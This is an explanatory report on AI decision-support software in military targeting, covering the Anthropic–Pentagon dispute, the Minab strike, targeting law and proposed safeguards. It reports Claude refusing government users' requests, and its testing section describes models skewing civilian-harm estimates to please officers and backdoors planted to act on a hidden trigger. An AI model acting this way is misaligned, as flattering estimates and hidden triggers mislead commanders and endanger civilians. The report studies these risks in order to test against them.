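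The Army's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Early prototypes often have serious flaws, and a security review is meant to find them before soldiers depend on the system. The Army has since chosen Anduril, still in partnership with Palantir, to lead work on the common data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). An Army official told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. These steps address the complaint about unchecked software. But a code scan may not reveal that a clerk can open Top Secret files, because bug-free software can still have the wrong permissions. A better test would be to log in as users with different clearances and try to open documents they should not see.

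The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to how Chiulli had raised the problem. He said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should discuss such concerns instead, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). A conversation may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but it leaves officials who take over the programme later with no written record of what was said or which faults to check for in the next version.

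### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objections

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about a supplier's limits on what its system may be used for. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

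Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it switch suppliers if it wished.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do and that a company should not add limits of its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have "any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could hardly plan an operation around a tool that might need such a call.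 Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think-tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

Anthropic's case was stronger on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer knows a good deal about where its product fails and has good reason to rule out uses it considers unsafe. How much surveillance a country should allow is a political question, and an elected government has a better claim to answer it than a company. Still, a company can decline to sell for a purpose it objects to, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere; the lawsuits were about the penalties that followed.

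On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

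In August the California district court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The court also found that Anthropic could not alter Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

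On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

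The two courts described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. The California court found that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model may refuse a request because of its training without anyone at the company knowing. An unexpected refusal matters more to a commander than a contract term, since it can leave a question unanswered in the middle of an operation. Staff can check for such refusals before relying on a model.

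Removing Claude took months. In March, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran war (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By September, Michael said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", about 90 per cent of the whole transition was complete, and relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

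A supplier's limits on how its model is used last only as long as the customer stays with that supplier. Some members of Congress want Congress to set the rules instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A law would apply to the Pentagon regardless of which model it bought.

Anthropic's two limits also did little to restrict decision support. In June, Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the Minab school strike, but that such use would not have violated the company's limits. The relevant limit covered lethal autonomous warfare, and according to the available accounts, people approved the strike.

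### Wrong data in authorised hands

Access rules can prevent many leaks by limiting who can read a file. They also make misuse harder and can stop an intruder from changing a school's record to "barracks". But they don't help when an authorized officer reads a record that is wrong. Nothing in the published accounts of Minab suggests that anyone saw or used data without permission, so even with perfect access control, the same staff would have received the same outdated record.

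Strict rules on who may edit a record can preserve a mistake. If only three people may change the target database, an analyst who spots a playground in a new image has to persuade one of them to act. A headquarters could instead let any reader attach a dated comment that everyone sees, while letting only a few people change a target's status. An enemy with a stolen account might then protect a real barracks by commenting that it was a school, so somebody would have to check the comments. The resulting delay seems acceptable for fixed targets.

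### Compartments against sharing

The major has three reports that suggest the militia uses the sawmill, and the model's answer will probably agree with them. A fourth report describes families sleeping there, but she has no sign that it exists. She could check every source available to her and still approve a strike that kills the families.

Something similar happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA learned in early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda who became one of the hijackers, had an American visa, but he did not go on a watchlist until August 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks criticised the assumption behind need-to-know rules that an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. In the sawmill example, the informant's handler may not know that anyone is planning to bomb the building.

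Military leaders still complain about divided data. In October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said Army data was "siloed in all these different places" instead of being available where soldiers need it, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

But wide sharing also has risks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many soldiers could search. Suppose each reader of a file has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about one in 2,000 with 50 readers, and 63 per cent with 100,000, which is roughly the number of people who use Maven. If informants expect their names to leak, they will stop talking, and nobody will learn about the families in the sawmill.

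However, the major only needs to know that she should not bomb the building yet, and she can learn that without seeing the informant's report. Software with access to every compartment could compare each proposed target with all the files and return a short message, such as "Contact this office before approving". The office could then tell her that civilians are inside without explaining how it knows. This would protect the informant much better than opening the compartment to every planner, and the warning would still reach a planner the handler had never heard of.

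Even a warning like this could reveal where informants are, because a spy in the headquarters could propose one building after another and note which ones triggered it. Limiting how many checks each officer can run and investigating odd patterns would make that harder. The checking software would also be an especially valuable target for hackers because it could read everything, so few people should be able to change it or search it directly.

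## Human approval, testing and the law

American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but its main rules apply to weapons, not to the software that proposes targets. The Department of Defense first issued those rules, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

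The directive has no rules for software that suggests targets to the operator. If an officer takes 20 seconds to accept a building from a ranked list and sends a missile to its coordinates, a person has still selected the target. IAPS blames the gap on a "flawed presumption" that decision-support systems preserve human judgement because they only shape the use of force. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

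The law of war and the usual targeting procedures still apply to every strike, regardless of the software used to propose it. But decision-support software is not subject to the directive's requirements, such as its review process for new weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

Simply extending the directive to decision support would leave much undefined. Its central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how forces use a weapon. That flexibility is reasonable, but the phrase gives an officer with 100 targets to approve no guidance on how long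 to look at each.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and holds commanders accountable for its lawful use, but it does not mention decision-support systems by name. Small Wars Journal noted that it promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out.

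Defence law has changed only in minor ways. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. It also set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Neither provision governs how an officer approves a target that software has proposed.

The 2027 defence bill could go much further. The House committee's version covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version specifies more of what a system must have, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House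 had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only committee approval, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead proposes counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, this definition would still leave out a system that proposes a target and waits for approval. The House wording fits decision support better because it is based on the software's influence on a decision.

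Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but warns that the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. If someone measures the software's error rates, Congress could deal with this by tying the strictest checks to them.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and three of these duties depend heavily on judgement. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but lawyers widely regard the provisions described here as binding on all states by custom.

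The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks therefore loses that status when it becomes a school, even if a database still lists it as a barracks. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school or a home, the attacker must presume it is civilian. The law does not define doubt as a percentage, so an officer who sees a score of 70 from an AI system still has to decide whether doubt remains.

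Software can estimate the harm to civilians, but the rule of proportionality still requires a commander to judge whether that harm would be excessive. The estimate can rest on a false belief. Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike points out that an officer who thought the school was an empty military building might have expected almost no civilian deaths, which would have made the strike look proportionate.

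The duty of precautions is the most relevant to AI. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must take constant care to spare civilians throughout planning and execution. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew under fire may have a minute to look at one image, while planners who have had a naval base on their target list for years can order a new image.

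### When is it reasonable to rely on the software?

The American military accepts that commanders can act only on the information they have. In its view, a commander who reasonably and honestly believes that a target is lawful has met the obligation even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Whether a commander has met it therefore depends largely on what counts as reasonable.

According to Just Security, the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. The data were years out of date, the target could not move, and the school was visible in unclassified satellite images. The same reasoning would apply if a model had labelled the site a target.

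To rely reasonably on a system's output, an officer would need to know what evidence it rests on, how old that evidence is and how often similar outputs have been wrong in similar conditions. The officer would also have to look for evidence that the target is wrong and make whatever checks time allowed. If nobody has measured the error rate, a high-confidence label gives the officer little reason to believe the output, although an urgent threat may still justify acting on that output.

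In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo examine earlier stages of the process, using the reported Israeli systems as a case study. They argue that such software is increasingly used to help identify, select and nominate targets. This can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. Before a commander sees a nominated target, someone may have had to decide what counts as membership of an armed group, and the software may have applied that decision thousands of times.

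Even a careful final review can't make up for a failure at those earlier stages if it relies on the same file. American lawyers take part in targeting at each level of command, but Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error at Minab. Requiring a lawyer to review every target is therefore a much stronger safeguard if the lawyer can also request a new image.

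AI could also raise the legal standard for checking targets. Without software that can compare 1,000 target records with recent reports overnight, a commander might honestly say there is no time to do it. Once such a tool is available and works, it is harder to call that check infeasible. IAPS wants the Pentagon to require a legal review of decision-support software itself as a "means or method of warfare", like the review a new weapon gets.

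A breach of these duties is not always a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security therefore considers dereliction of duty, an offence in American military law, a more realistic charge for Minab, because negligence can be enough. Later press reports that senior officers were warned about old intelligence strengthen that case, though they do not show that anyone knew this building was a school. But the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update a record or an engineer who left its date off the screen.

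### Safeguards at the approval step

Mistaken targets get past reviewers for several reasons, and a safeguard that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

An independent second source protects against a false claim that everyone has repeated. In July, a bipartisan group in the House proposed that, for five years, commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt, presumably because there is so little time to respond.

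The bill is aimed at the right problem, but a source can be free of AI without being independent. At Minab, an officer could have compared Maven's entry with the official target database, a non-AI source, and found that they matched, but the entry had probably come from that database. A new satellite image in which a model had spotted a playground would have been much more useful, though it might not satisfy the bill. A better rule would require separately collected evidence, whether or not software helped to interpret it.

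Expiry dates on target records address information that was once true but no longer is. Suppose a database holds 10,000 fixed military sites and one in 200 turns civilian each year. After ten years without a check, about 490 records are wrong. If analysts recheck every site once a year and notice every change, about 25 are wrong at any time. At two hours per site, the rechecks would take about a dozen full-time analysts. As in the warehouse example, analysts would need new evidence to renew a record.

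Minimum review times are meant to stop officers from approving targets at a glance. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, spending five minutes on each would take about 28 hours, or four people working eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 11 people. Staffing is therefore a weak argument against such a rule for planned targets, although troops under fire would need an exception. The rule could not ensure that officers use the time to examine the target. IAPS wants operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, but does not propose a minimum time.

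A daily limit on targets per reviewer addresses fatigue and overload. Even with a minimum of five minutes per target, one person could approve 96 targets in an eight-hour shift. A limit of 40 would allow 12 minutes for each, and 1,000 targets in a day would need 25 reviewers. A commander with only ten reviewers would have to find more or approve at most 400 targets that day. The limit should count buildings, because a unit could otherwise list a base with 30 buildings as one target, and the reviewer might miss the one that had become a clinic.

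Some mistakes get through even though somebody suspected them. Requiring staff to record doubts would help, as long as each doubt stays attached to the target and appears on the next reviewer's screen. The analyst who noticed the change at Minab in 2019 wrote it down, but in a separate tool. A recorded doubt can also matter legally, because doubt about a school or a home triggers the presumption that it is civilian. Staff might protect themselves by adding "identity uncertain" to every file, which would soon make the words meaningless. To discourage this, the form could have fields for exactly what is in doubt and which evidence would settle it.

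A reviewer who sees a problem needs the authority to halt the strike. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require that designated people be able to overrule a system and terminate it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). Switching off decision-support software may not be enough, because the target may already be on a pilot's list. The analyst or lawyer needs the power to take the target off that list until a more senior officer gives a written reason for restoring it.

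The halt also has to come early. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the Minab strike between the first missile and the next. By one account they were less than a minute apart, which left hardly any time to see the damage, let alone stop the second missile. A halt could also apply to the software. If one strike shows that a new model version mistakes school buses for troop carriers, somebody should be able to suspend that version everywhere the same day.

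### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command now requires staff to do more to review and update planned targets before commanders authorise strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The command also uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, and has added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence to give analysts a better picture of civilian activity near targets.

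Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Besides re-examining the intelligence behind a target, the software can now help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, so a flagged school stays on the target list until a person removes it.

The new check is independent only if it uses data beyond the target database and the reports that led to the original entry. If Maven rereads only those, it may detect that the record is old, but it has no separate evidence of what the building is now. Public material can provide that evidence. Information about the Minab school, for example, had been publicly available online for years.

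A check may still depend on the original source even when it uses new data. If the same image model first labels a building as a barracks and later checks the label, it may make the same mistake twice. Suppose 20 records on a list are wrong and a fully independent check catches 80 per cent of errors, leaving four. If the check instead repeats the original source's mistake in ten of the 20 cases, it misses those ten and two of the others, leaving 12.

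Central Command could estimate how many errors its checks miss by having people and software review the same targets separately. If the people find 30 wrong records and the software finds 40, with 20 found by both, the software has found two-thirds of the errors that the people found. If the two checks are independent, the software's 40 are probably about two-thirds of all the errors, so the total would be about 60. Together the checks have found 50, which leaves about ten undetected. If both checks tend to miss the same kinds of error, more than ten remain. Planting some records known to be wrong would help to show whether they do.

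Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases. An analyst may use it to discover that a barracks has become a clinic and remove the building from the next day's strikes, but the database will still list it as a barracks. Another headquarters could then draw up a target list from the same record. The command needs someone responsible for getting the original record corrected and confirming that the change has reached every copy.

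The changes are sensible, and the use of public sources is probably the most valuable of them. No one has published a count of the mistakes they have caught. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could lead to another deadly error. Staff may also check less themselves because they expect Maven to do it, as some reportedly did before the strike on the school.

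### Testing people and software together

Human review can make the results of good software worse. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 buildings and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every classification and corrects 20 of those mistakes, but also overrules 40 correct answers. The final results contain 70 errors, but someone testing the software alone would count only 50.

The total number of errors can also be misleading. A team that makes 70 errors, nearly all of them by rejecting barracks as targets, may be much safer for civilians than a team that makes 50, half of them by approving schools as targets.

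Tests should match the terrain and working conditions in which a system will be used. Detectors can fail in unfamiliar terrain, and officers who do well with clear images in a quiet room may do much worse at night with a queue of 100 targets. Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill also requires systems to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.

Even a simple test needs a lot of cases. To be 95 per cent confident that a team's error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 cases without a single error. If they want the same confidence for each of two regions in each of three seasons, they need about 1,800. They need to test again after each important update, because a new model may fix old errors and introduce others. They also need fresh cases, since developers who know the old ones can tune the software to pass them.

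IAPS lists some faults that ordinary accuracy tests could miss. A model might skew its answers toward what officers want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm when a high estimate would hinder the mission. Testers could check for this by submitting the same building twice, once with a note that the commander is eager to strike it, and comparing the estimates. An opponent might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. This is much harder to detect because testers do not know the trigger.

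The Senate bill would give the Pentagon's weapons-testing office the job of checking how systems perform in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. If Congress approves both, the office may soon have more testing to do with fewer people.

The separate office for responsible AI, which writes guidance and coordinates policy, is also behind. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to a GAO report described by Oliverio. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Trump's June memorandum ordered officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October, but it lets them keep the methods classified.

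Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", whereas some supporters of rapid adoption see testing as a delay. His argument is strongest for detectors and target lists, because hitting a school instead of the enemy is also a military failure. It is weaker when a strike would destroy a real military target but cause unacceptable harm to civilians, so the estimates of civilian harm need testing as well.

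### International commitments

International talks, like American policy, have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has met under a UN weapons convention since 2016, and states still disagree about definitions, according to Just Security's article on the Pentagon's terms. The UN aimed for a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026, but there is still no treaty. Even a treaty might not have covered software that leaves the final decision to a person.

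The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, is broader and includes decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, committing themselves to legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life and training that reduces the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states keep these commitments.

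Summits on responsible military AI have produced similar promises, but support from the largest military powers has declined. The United States and China both backed the first call to action, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the Seoul summit in 2024. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its document, but the United States and China did not.

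The UN held informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026. They covered more than autonomous weapons, so states could discuss decision support there, but they were not treaty negotiations. States could make progress without a treaty by sharing test methods or agreeing how to mark schools and hospitals in target databases, neither of which would require them to reveal their targets.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its binding requirements for human oversight and record-keeping therefore do not apply to a German or French military targeting tool. The exclusion does not cover a police force that uses the same software to look for ordinary criminals, so a burglary suspect could have legal protections against a faulty match that the Act does not give to a person on a military target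 list.
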